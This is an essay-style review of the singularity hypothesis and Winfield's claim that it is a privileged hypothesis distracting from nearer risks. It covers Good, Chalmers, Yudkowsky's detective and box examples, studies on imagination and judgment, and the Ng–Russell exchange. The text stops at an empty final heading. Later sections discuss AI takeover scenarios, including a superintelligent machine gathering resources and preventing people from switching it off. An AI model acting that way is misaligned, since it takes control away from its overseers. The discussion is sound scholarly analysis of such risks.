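# The singularity hypothesis, attention to nearer risks, and the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis

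## The singularity hypothesis and the complaint made against it in 2014

The singularity hypothesis is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will one day take over the work of improving AI. Each improved system would be better than the last at making the next improvement, and this loop would carry machines so far beyond human intelligence that the continuity of human history would break. Some people who find this plausible fear that it could end in human extinction. Many others find it implausible, and some of them also complain that talk of runaway machines draws attention away from closer and better documented dangers. The roboticist Alan Winfield made both objections in a short article for *The Guardian*, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014). Winfield thought that people worrying about a singularity were making a specific error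 of reasoning and losing sight of the risks of climate change and bioterrorism.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Most writers now say superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual domain. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people could, and that machine can design a better one still. This loop, in which each improved AI is better able to make the next improvement, is known as recursive self-improvement. Good called the resulting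 accelerating growth in AI ability an "intelligence explosion".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later turned the reasoning into an argument with three explicit premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon afterwards, which Chalmers suggests means intelligence as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Good's observation about machine design supports the third premise. Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems,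 which Chalmers admits a critic might deny.

Proponents have made bold predictions about timing, several of which Chalmers collects. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, but he had dropped that estimate by the time Chalmers wrote. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. The argument does not depend on the early dates, though the failed predictions bear on how much to trust the people who made them.

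In 1965, Good was hopeful about the intelligence explosion. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good's famous passage tend to leave out two things. One is the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The other is the condition Good attached to his claim that the machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, which is that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first published version of the argument therefore included both the promise of such a machine and the worry about controlling it. Barrat also reports that Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, remembered Good later changing his mind about the intelligence explosion.

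### What the hypothesis claims

People use "singularity" loosely. Chalmers distinguishes three senses: a loose sense (technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's mechanism. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, defines it more precisely in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). His definition has three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will produce a break in human history.

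The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, not computing speed, economic output or the number of machines in use, although writers have proposed explosions in some of those too.

Accelerating growth is a stronger requirement than it sounds. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in machine intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Both are exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays fixed. Most proponents have had in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster because the percentage rate itself rises, so that the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

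An early illustration by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, shows how growth could reach infinity in a finite time, though it concerns computing speed and not intelligence. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year and, after another doubling, the next two in six months. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds four, so in theory speed passes every finite level within four years. Literal infinity is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

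The third part of the hypothesis, the break in history, is a point after which the human future depends mainly on what the machines do. That could be good or bad. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers. Someone who expects a singularity may or may not expect it to pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Kurzweil believes in the singularity and looks forward to it.

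### The panel of 2009

Five years before Winfield's article, a group of leading AI researchers made a similar complaint. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened them in 2008 to consider AI's long-term future, and they met at Asilomar in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by the panel's chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes the members as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup remarked that the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook the many questions about building and using ordinary AI. The subgroup wanted scientists to explain to outsiders why they were comfortable, and to turn attention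 back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The challenges it had in mind all concerned AI. Other subgroups worked on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, on criminals and hostile governments using AI for malicious ends, and on who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage. The interim report is weak evidence of neglect. It records the impression of a group of experts, with no count of articles, grants or researchers, and the people it accuses of dwelling on the far future are laypeople and novelists, who did not decide how much money went to privacy research. The panel did not dismiss the subject, either. Some members wanted more work on what "intelligence explosion" means, so that somebody could estimate how likely the different versions are.

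In the opening statement that became Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield recalls that a science journalist phoned him in 2009 to ask whether it was surprising that the AAAI would meet to discuss robot ethics. Winfield said no, and they agreed that it was a rather dull story. The headline that Sunday was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots".

The chairs republished the report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) in a book on the singularity, with two short replies. In one, the researcher Itamar Arel attributes the panel's scepticism partly to disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warns that dismissing such scenarios might turn out to be an enormous historical mistake. In the other, which is friendlier, Vinge says he thinks the singularity is a very different kind of concern from climate change because avoiding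 disaster is only part of it. He expects people to join the work over time, mostly for happy reasons, and sees no need for anyone to be a lone voice of warning. Horvitz, one of the chairs, has since taken a more balanced position. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) notes a growing divide in the field between short-term and long-term concerns and calls both critically important.

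### What Winfield wrote

By 2014, people with very large audiences were voicing the worry. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I*, a sceptical magazine column, quotes two warnings from that year. Elon Musk tweeted a recommendation of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race.

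Winfield's article went up on 9 August, according to *The Guardian*'s archived topic page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014). The summary beneath its headline called the fears "misplaced" but allowed that some caution was in order. Winfield did not deny that there is a route to disaster. He described one and broke it into five conditions, in a passage that Shermer reproduces:

1. People succeed in building an AI equivalent to a human.
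2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It goes on to improve itself into a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI begins, by accident or out of malice, to consume resources.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

If all of that happens, Winfield conceded, "we may well have a problem", but he judged that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". He gave no probability for any of the five conditions in this passage. His argument relies on the fact that all five must hold, and the probability of that can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one. Only three of the conditions (building the AI, its self-understanding and its self-improvement) make up a version of the singularity hypothesis. The other two (its consumption of resources and the failure to switch it off) would turn a superintelligence into a catastrophe.

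Winfield made the charge of fallacy in another passage, which the robotics site Robohub reprinted as *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). Privileging the hypothesis, a phrase from an essay by Yudkowsky, means singling out one hypothesis for attention without enough evidence to prefer it to its many rivals. Winfield compared it to being asked to consider the possibility that humans will invent faster-than-light travel within the next hundred years, and then hearing one nightmare after another that might follow from its misuse. By the end, he suggested, you would be ready to forget about climate change and demand a halt to all research on faster-than-light travel. You would have been persuaded by the nightmares, without being given any reason to think that the technology is coming.

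Winfield named "man-made climate change, or bioterrorism" as things people ought to worry about. Neither is a harm done by AI. Most later critics who call superintelligence a distraction mean a distraction from what AI is already doing to people. Thorstad opens by quoting the AAAI panel's complaint, and offers bias, opaque systems and distorted labour markets as the better-evidenced issues. The difference affects where one would look for the damage. Attention lost from climate change should show up in public debate and public spending as a whole, where AI of any kind is one subject among hundreds, while attention lost from biased algorithms should show up among the much smaller number of people who study, fund and regulate AI.

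Winfield's own list moved in the same direction. At the 2017 debate he called out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" and asked people to worry instead about the "rather unintelligent" AIs that were deciding on loans and driving cars, and about who would share in the wealth AI creates. That October, in the interview behind the BBC's *Prof Winfield* (2017), he called it "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said the real concerns were jobs, weapons, and safety standards for driverless cars, care robots and medical AI. In *AI and why we should all be worried*, a talk for a science café in Swindon, Winfield (2025) looks back at the *Guardian* article and says flatly that AI itself does not pose an existential threat. The rest of the talk is about energy and water, the badly paid people who label data and vet violent content, and crimes committed with faked voices and videos. He also lists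 climate change again, this time as a problem that AI makes worse.

In the 2025 talk, Winfield also attributes so much attention to the singularity to two things: wealthy middle-aged men who hope a benevolent super-AI will make them immortal, and an old public appetite for stories, from the Golem to *The Matrix*, in which people play god and it goes wrong. Such motives would explain attention that the evidence doesn't justify, but they don't show that the evidence is poor, because people with bad reasons for believing something may still be right.

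### Four claims in one argument

Winfield's argument merges four claims that each need a different kind of support. "Nearer risks" here are harms, from AI or other sources, that are already occurring or are likely within years and that do not require superintelligence.

1. The singularity hypothesis is improbable.
2. It gets more attention than the evidence for it earns.
3. That attention is taken from nearer risks.
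4. Those nearer risks deserve the attention more.

Winfield seems to have seen undue attention and diverted attention as two faults, since he introduced the second with the words "perhaps worse". Either can occur without the other. A newspaper might give a page to superintelligence on very little evidence and make room by dropping its film reviews. That attention would be undeserved, but climate change and other nearer risks would lose no coverage. Or the evidence for an intelligence explosion might become excellent, and a ministry might move its only bioterrorism analyst over to study it. The new work would be justified, but nobody at the ministry would be studying bioterrorism. Economists call this kind of loss crowding out. Only evidence about what people and institutions actually do, and how budgets change, can establish it, so showing that the singularity hypothesis is far-fetched would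 not be enough.

A low probability does not settle how much attention a singularity deserves, either. Chalmers holds that even a small chance of one would justify thinking about what forms it might take and whether anyone can influence the outcome. Whether nearer risks deserve more attention depends on how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much good the attention could do. The stakes might lead someone to put an intelligence explosion ahead of bioterrorism even if they think it unlikely. A person who thinks an explosion likely might still put bioterrorism first, if they believe that nothing done now would change what happens.

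## What it means to privilege a hypothesis

Winfield took the name of the fallacy from Yudkowsky, who is on the other side of the debate and coined it in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009). The essay does not mention AI. Its examples are a murder, a dispute about quantum physics, and arguments for the existence of God. Yudkowsky's opinion on AI carries enough weight that a later post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, set off a long argument about how far others should defer to it.

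In *Privileging The Hypothesis*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov specify that people must already have evidence for singling out a hypothesis, not just hope to find some once they start looking. The fallacy is giving a hypothesis attention without that evidence, so a person can commit it without believing the hypothesis or even calling it likely.

### The detective's suggestion

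In Yudkowsky's example, the police of Largeville, a town of a million people, are investigating a fatal stabbing with no witnesses and no fingerprints. One detective admits that nothing points to anyone, but proposes that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since it could have been him. Yudkowsky says that proposing Snodgrass without a reason for choosing him violates his rights, even if the proposal is only that the police spend some time thinking about him. The reason need not be one that a court would accept, and hearsay from an informant might be enough.

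Privileging a hypothesis can lead people to misread real evidence. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect: Mortimer (brown hair), Frederick (black hair) and Helen (blonde). A witness then says that the person leaving the alley had brown hair. The police announce that Mortimer did it, because the witness has ruled out the other two, but they have ignored the 999,997 other possible suspects. If half of Largeville has brown hair, half a million suspects remain, and the probability that Mortimer did it has risen only from one in a million to one in 500,000.

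### How much evidence it takes

The brown hair is one bit of evidence, which means it doubles the odds that Mortimer is the murderer. If everyone in town is equally likely to be guilty at the start, the odds against him are 999,999 to 1, and it takes about twenty doublings to make them even.

| Bits of evidence against Mortimer | Odds multiplied by | Probability that he did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
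| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 12% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 94% |

A detective who had gathered ten bits of evidence would be halfway to even odds but would seem to have almost nothing, since the odds against Mortimer would still be a thousand to one. Going from 17 bits to 24 takes him from an outside chance to near certainty. Gathering those last seven bits looks like solving the case, but it is less work than gathering the first 17.

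Yudkowsky illustrates this with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and detectors that each supply one bit of evidence. Suppose each detector always beeps over the diamond and beeps half the time over an empty box. If we keep only the boxes that set off the first detector and test those with another, and so on, each round eliminates about half of the remaining empty boxes. Narrowing a billion boxes to ten means cutting the number by a factor of 100 million, which takes 27 rounds, since 2^27 is about 134 million. Each of the ten boxes then has odds of 1 to 9. Four more bits in favour of the right one multiply its odds by 16, to 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64 percent. (Three bits would give 8 to 9, just short of even.) So 27 of the 31 bits go into finding ten boxes worth examining individually. Someone who proposes a box for no reason has skipped those 27 bits, and everybody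 who then debates that box is acting as though that evidence existed.

Yudkowsky takes this reasoning further in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if observations of the 1919 solar eclipse contradicted general relativity, and Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends his confidence. If there are 100 million possible theories, and each wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, about a hundred wrong theories will still pass. Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence to arrive at the right equations, and it would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory but too little to be confident in it.

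Readers objected that most theorists who feel sure of their theory are wrong. Einstein may have been the lucky one among many physicists who each bet on a different branch of mathematics. The objection applies to any hypothesis with a brilliant author, including those of I. J. Good and Kurzweil, because a brilliant person can propose a hypothesis without having the 27 bits of evidence for it. The arithmetic shows how much evidence a person needs to be justified, which may be far more than the person had.

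Showing that someone has privileged a hypothesis also requires a list of rivals and a starting probability for each. In the Largeville murder example, the census provides a list of suspects, but real detectives would rightly begin with the people who knew the victim rather than treat every resident as equally likely. Nobody has a similar list of theories about the next hundred years, and anyone can make the alternatives look many or few by describing them differently. For example, someone who puts his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he either wins or loses is counting millions of losing tickets as one alternative.

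### Doubt moved to the wrong place

Yudkowsky describes another way of committing the fallacy, which starts from real uncertainty. A creationist notices that biologists disagree about some part of evolutionary theory, says that nobody really knows which theory is right, and concludes that it might be intelligent design. But the biologists are unsure only about which natural process was responsible. Suppose they split their confidence 60 to 40 between two such processes, and a new fossil makes it 50 to 50. They are now less sure, but they still have no reason to shift any probability to a designer, unless a designer would have been more likely than either process to leave that fossil. Even if some probability did shift to explanations outside nature, it would have to be divided among the creationist's God and every other god or designer that anyone could propose.

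According to Yudkowsky, people who privilege a hypothesis tend to repeat that it is possible or that nobody can disprove it. They call each piece of contrary evidence inconclusive, look forward to evidence that may arrive one day, and describe in glowing detail hypothetical observations that would confirm the idea. Winfield's series of nightmares about faster-than-light travel is closely related.

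The essay's longest example is also its most disputed. The equations of quantum mechanics describe a particle as being in many states at once, yet a measurement finds only one. One response is to postulate that the other states vanish, or "collapse", when somebody measures the particle. The many-worlds interpretation omits this postulate and holds that all the outcomes occur, in separate branches, but it has trouble explaining why we observe each result with the probability we do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had offered this gap as a reason to keep considering the possibility of a single world. Yudkowsky replied that people should instead look for some other theory that resembles the rest of physics, which collapse does not.

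One commenter on *Privileging the Hypothesis* objected that an idea nearly everyone had relied on until recently is not an arbitrary guess, and compared it to an ancient tradition that Troy stood on a certain hill, which is a decent reason to dig there. Another listed four other interpretations of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky had left out, so evidence against collapse supported many-worlds less than he thought. I find the second objection hard to answer.

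 The accuser has to decide which theories count as the normal ones, and here Yudkowsky put his own favourite among them.

### Neighbouring errors

A hypothesis with a low prior probability can still deserve attention. Before there is any evidence, the real murderer has the same one-in-a-million probability of guilt as Mortimer. After 27 rounds with the detectors, each of the ten remaining boxes is probably empty but still worth examining.

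The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking it more likely that Mortimer killed the victim over a debt than that Mortimer killed the victim. Anyone can spot this mistake by comparing the two probabilities, but spotting a privileged hypothesis requires knowing the evidence and the rival hypotheses. A detailed story can encourage both errors, and Yudkowsky holds that each added detail needs its own evidence to justify considering it, as well as to justify believing it.

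Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for an idea and overlooking the evidence against it, can only begin once someone has an idea in mind. The detective gives the police one by suggesting Mortimer. Police without the bias would spend an afternoon investigating him and then drop him, while ordinary police may convince themselves that they should arrest him.

The availability heuristic, which is judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, is one way this happens. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reported experiments on it with 877 people. Ease of recall generally matched real frequency, but other factors also affected it and led to systematic errors. After a morning spent talking about Mortimer, his name comes to mind easily. The heuristic can also mislead people when nobody has proposed a hypothesis, as when someone who has just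 watched news of a plane crash overestimates the danger of flying.

*Privileging the Question*, a 2013 LessWrong post, extends Yudkowsky's idea from answers to questions. Its examples are gay marriage, gun control and immigration. The American media discussed these constantly, but its author doubted that they were the most important questions even in politics. Thinking about them takes attention away from something better, and a person can reason flawlessly about gun control without asking where the question came from. The post suggests asking what one plans to do with an answer. Having no plan is a bad sign, unless the motive is curiosity.

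Winfield's complaint about climate change and bioterrorism fits this post better than it fits the essay whose phrase he used. A question can get too much attention even when the evidence for one answer is overwhelming, and a hypothesis chosen without evidence may still concern the most important question there is. One reader of the post argued that a hundred chemists working on the most important problem in chemistry would achieve less than if ten worked on it and ninety worked on other things, so people should look for the biggest problem they are unusually well placed to solve. By that reasoning, a few researchers may be right to spend their careers on a question that doesn't deserve wide public attention.

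### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

Yudkowsky writes that, when there are many possible answers, "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence". This is partly a psychological claim, and psychologists had been testing a similar one since the 1970s.

In Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's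 record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined event, but this had no additional effect.

Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) proposes a reason why people become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining or imagining it. To do either, they temporarily assume that the hypothesis is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. While they do so, the hypothesis shapes how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they weigh it, so they give the alternatives less consideration. On this view, any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true will raise confidence in it.

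Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured how large the effect can be. They gave students the records of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each record included four answers from a test of whether the firefighter preferred risky or cautious actions. Two answers were risky in both cases, so the records showed no link between riskiness and success. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others had to explain why they might make worse ones, and a control group did maths problems. Afterwards, all the students estimated the real correlation between riskiness and success, on a scale from -1 to 1. The average was 0.65 among those who had explained a positive link, -0.17 among those who had explained a negative one, and 0.32 in the control group. The groups did not differ in confidence.

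The same experiment found a remedy, which was to explain a second relationship after the first. Students who explained two different relationships in this way gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, about the same as the control group. The second relationship did not have to be the opposite of the first, but a later experiment in the series found that it did have to seem plausible. An alternative that nobody takes seriously may therefore not help much.

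The research closest to Yudkowsky's detective example is on how people treat possibilities that nobody has named. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways a hypothesis could be true raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis and two other named diseases. Gastroenteritis averaged 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

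In another of their experiments, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of just one outcome. The averages were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for dying later within the year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer than that. Exactly one of the four must happen, yet the averages add up to 164 percent. When Redelmeier and colleagues offered medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost exactly 100. Asking about a possibility did not by itself inflate its judged probability, but it did when there were several alternatives and the question didn't list them.

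Mortimer is in that position, since the other 999,999 suspects are unnamed. But none of these experiments involved a hypothesis that started at one in a million. Gastroenteritis and a Carter victory were already plausible before anyone asked about them, so the results support the direction of Yudkowsky's claim, but "more than halfway" remains a figure of speech. The effect also doesn't depend on the hypothesis being alarming. People who imagined a Ford victory judged it more likely, and someone who spends an evening imagining AI progress petering out should expect to find that more likely too.

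### Three hard cases

People sometimes study an unlikely hypothesis because the consequences would be serious if it were true. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about a woman with a fever, a headache and tender sinuses, who had been taking steroids for lupus. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, including an infection inside the skull, 32 percent did. A doctor who orders the scan despite thinking sinusitis is by far the most likely diagnosis isn't necessarily privileging a hypothesis. Steroids weaken the immune system, so the patient's history already gives a reason to suspect infection, and the danger makes even a small probability worth checking.

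High stakes alone cannot justify singling out a hypothesis. The doctor could invent any number of equally deadly diseases, and their deadliness gives no reason to check for one before another. The doctor needs evidence to choose between them. In Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about a stranger who threatens some unimaginably large harm, the victim takes the threat seriously only because the harm would be so large.

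A hypothesis may also be very easy to check. If a phone call could establish where Mortimer was that night, it would be reasonable for the police to make it. Checking does harm only if they misread the result because they forget that they had no evidence for singling him out. Say they have a test that always implicates the murderer and wrongly implicates one innocent person in a thousand. If they test only Mortimer, with nothing else against him, and the result is positive, the probability that he did it is still only about one in a thousand, because the same test would implicate about a thousand innocent residents.

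A hypothesis can also be new without being privileged. General relativity was new in 1915, but it was a serious candidate before the eclipse observations because of what it already explained. An old tradition, as in the Troy example, deserves attention if somebody at the start of it knew something, but its age is worth little if people have only been repeating an accident. In both cases, it matters whether the process that produced the hypothesis was likely to favour true ones.

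### Belief and pursuit

Privileging the hypothesis may be a human weakness rather than a fallacy, since it is not an error of logic in the way that affirming a contradiction is. A perfectly rational detective with no leads could draw Mortimer's name from a hat, look into him, keep his probability at one in a million throughout, and go on to the next name. No step in this is invalid, and without leads, picking residents at random is as good a method as any other.

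Any system, human or not, can make the detective's mistake if it compares a few candidates and ignores the rest. For example, a speech-recognition program that can choose only from a fixed list of phrases will match an unexpected sentence to the nearest phrase on the list, however poor the fit. Even a perfect reasoner has limited time. Once there are some leads, spending the day on a name drawn from a hat is a bad use of that time, whatever probability the reasoner gives the name.

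Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it. Larry Laudan argued that scientists can have good reason to work on a theory they have no good reason to believe yet, for example because it is solving problems at a promising rate. In another essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky accepts that scientists must decide which ideas to test before any experiment has confirmed them, and he points out that the official rules of science include no method for choosing them.

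His detective story sets a stricter standard than that may suggest, because it condemns even asking the police to think about Mortimer. The two positions are consistent if bigger requests require more evidence. Police work already follows this rule. A rumour is enough for a phone call, but a search needs more evidence, an arrest needs more still, and a conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A critic who says a hypothesis is being privileged therefore has to say how much attention it is getting, what evidence had singled it out when the attention began, and which neglected rivals had as good a claim to that attention.

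## Whether the singularity hypothesis was singled out without evidence

Winfield's charge is about what people knew in 2014. If they had no evidence at the time to distinguish a singularity from the many other things that might happen this century, they were privileging the hypothesis, even if later events have supported it. Evidence from after 2014 is relevant to whether the hypothesis deserves attention now.

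### Faster than light

Winfield's comparison is with faster-than-light travel, which physics gives strong reasons to think will never happen. According to relativity, the energy needed to speed up an object keeps growing as it approaches the speed of light, and no finite amount is enough to get it there. A signal travelling faster than light would also, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. Physicists have found solutions to Einstein's equations in which a ship gets round the limit by bending the space around it, but these seem to need negative energy, which nobody knows how to make in anything like the necessary quantity.

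Human-level intelligence, on the other hand, already exists. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in their review of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence*, that Chalmers supports his first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so there can be no barrier in principle to people producing it too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists several limits on brains that computers escape. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, and its signals travel at most hundreds of metres a second. Computer chips can run at two billion cycles a second, and optical signals travel at the speed of light. These differences make it hard to believe that the human brain is the best thinking device that physics allows, though they don't show how to build a mind out of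 chips.

People were also trying to build human-level AI, whereas no company was making progress on a faster-than-light drive. In January 2014, seven months before Winfield's article, Google bought DeepMind, whose declared aim was to "solve intelligence". Programs were getting much better at recognising speech and images.

The comparison with faster-than-light travel is therefore a poor one for human-level AI, but it works better for the intelligence explosion. Billions of human minds exist, but there is no known case of a mind redesigning itself into a far cleverer one within a few years. No known law of nature forbids this, so an explosion is still more plausible than faster-than-light travel, but the existence of brains is little evidence about how quickly machines would improve once they had matched them. Winfield is still right that a technology's frightening consequences are no reason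 to expect it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco that worrying about killer robots today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't mind people starting committees to study the subject, but he didn't want to be on one.

The LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) quotes a longer version of the remark, which makes Ng's reasoning clearer. Ng accepted that people might one day be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he couldn't see how to work on either problem productively now. Someone could agree with that and still think superintelligence was certain to arrive eventually, so Ng's objection is quite different from Winfield's.

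The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article taken from his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that if people detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, they would not wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take. Russell also thinks Ng's Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

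The asteroid example assumes some of what Ng doubted, because astronomers could calculate the date of the impact and engineers would have some idea how to deflect the asteroid. In 2014 nobody could give a date for superintelligence, and few people could name an experiment that would make it safer. But this part of Ng's argument soon went out of date. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, dismisses the singularity but praises newer work on AI safety for dealing with real machine-learning systems and discussing practical ways to make them reliable.

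Russell also likes to tell how Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, described getting energy out of atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell (2016) conclude in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it.

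People pick such stories after the event, though, and experts have rightly dismissed plenty of inventions, including every perpetual motion machine. On its own, the story shows only that a confident expert can be wrong. Anyone who relies on it to defend the singularity is close to saying that nobody can disprove the singularity, which Yudkowsky counts among the signs of a privileged hypothesis. The story is more useful if we add a fact that Russell leaves out, which is that by 1933 physicists had spent about thirty years measuring the energy that radioactive atoms give off. They knew the energy was there, and Rutherford's doubt was about whether anyone could release it on demand. Similarly, human intelligence shows that intelligence at that level is possible, and the doubt is about whether anyone can build it.

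Ng still held this view in a later statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, where he called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks Ng's comparison no longer holds. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), he says that Ng had a point in 2015, when AI was confined to the laboratory, but that people are now betting more on AI than they have ever bet on a single technology.

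### The chain of ifs

Winfield also argued that a disaster requires five things to go wrong in a row. If each has a 50 percent chance, all five happen about 3 percent of the time. That rises to 33 percent if each has an 80 percent chance, and to 59 percent at 90 percent each. The overall risk is as low as 1 percent only if each has about a 40 percent chance. Showing that a disaster is improbable therefore requires estimating how likely each condition is, not just listing the five.

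Each probability must also be conditional on all the earlier events having happened. For three events, the probability of A, B and C together equals the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both A and B.

Winfield's last condition, that people fail to pull the plug, shows how much this can matter. Shermer reports approvingly that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, thought people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. With an ordinary machine they surely would. But in Winfield's story, the machine is superintelligent and already gathering resources by the time anyone tries to turn it off. Russell argues that such a machine would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. He compares switching it off to beating the champion Go program AlphaGo simply by putting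 stones on the right squares.

Suppose that people would fail to switch off a misbehaving machine 5 percent of the time in general, but 60 percent of the time if it were superintelligent. If the other four conditions have an 80 percent chance each, using the general figure makes the risk of disaster 2 percent, and using the correct conditional figure makes it 25 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

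Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. A reader of Shermer's column commented that the first two were the same, because it would be hard to stop an AI as clever as a human from finding out how it works. An AI may not need to understand itself fully, since human engineers have improved AI for decades without fully understanding it. It may also not need to match humans at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

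### The multiple-stage fallacy

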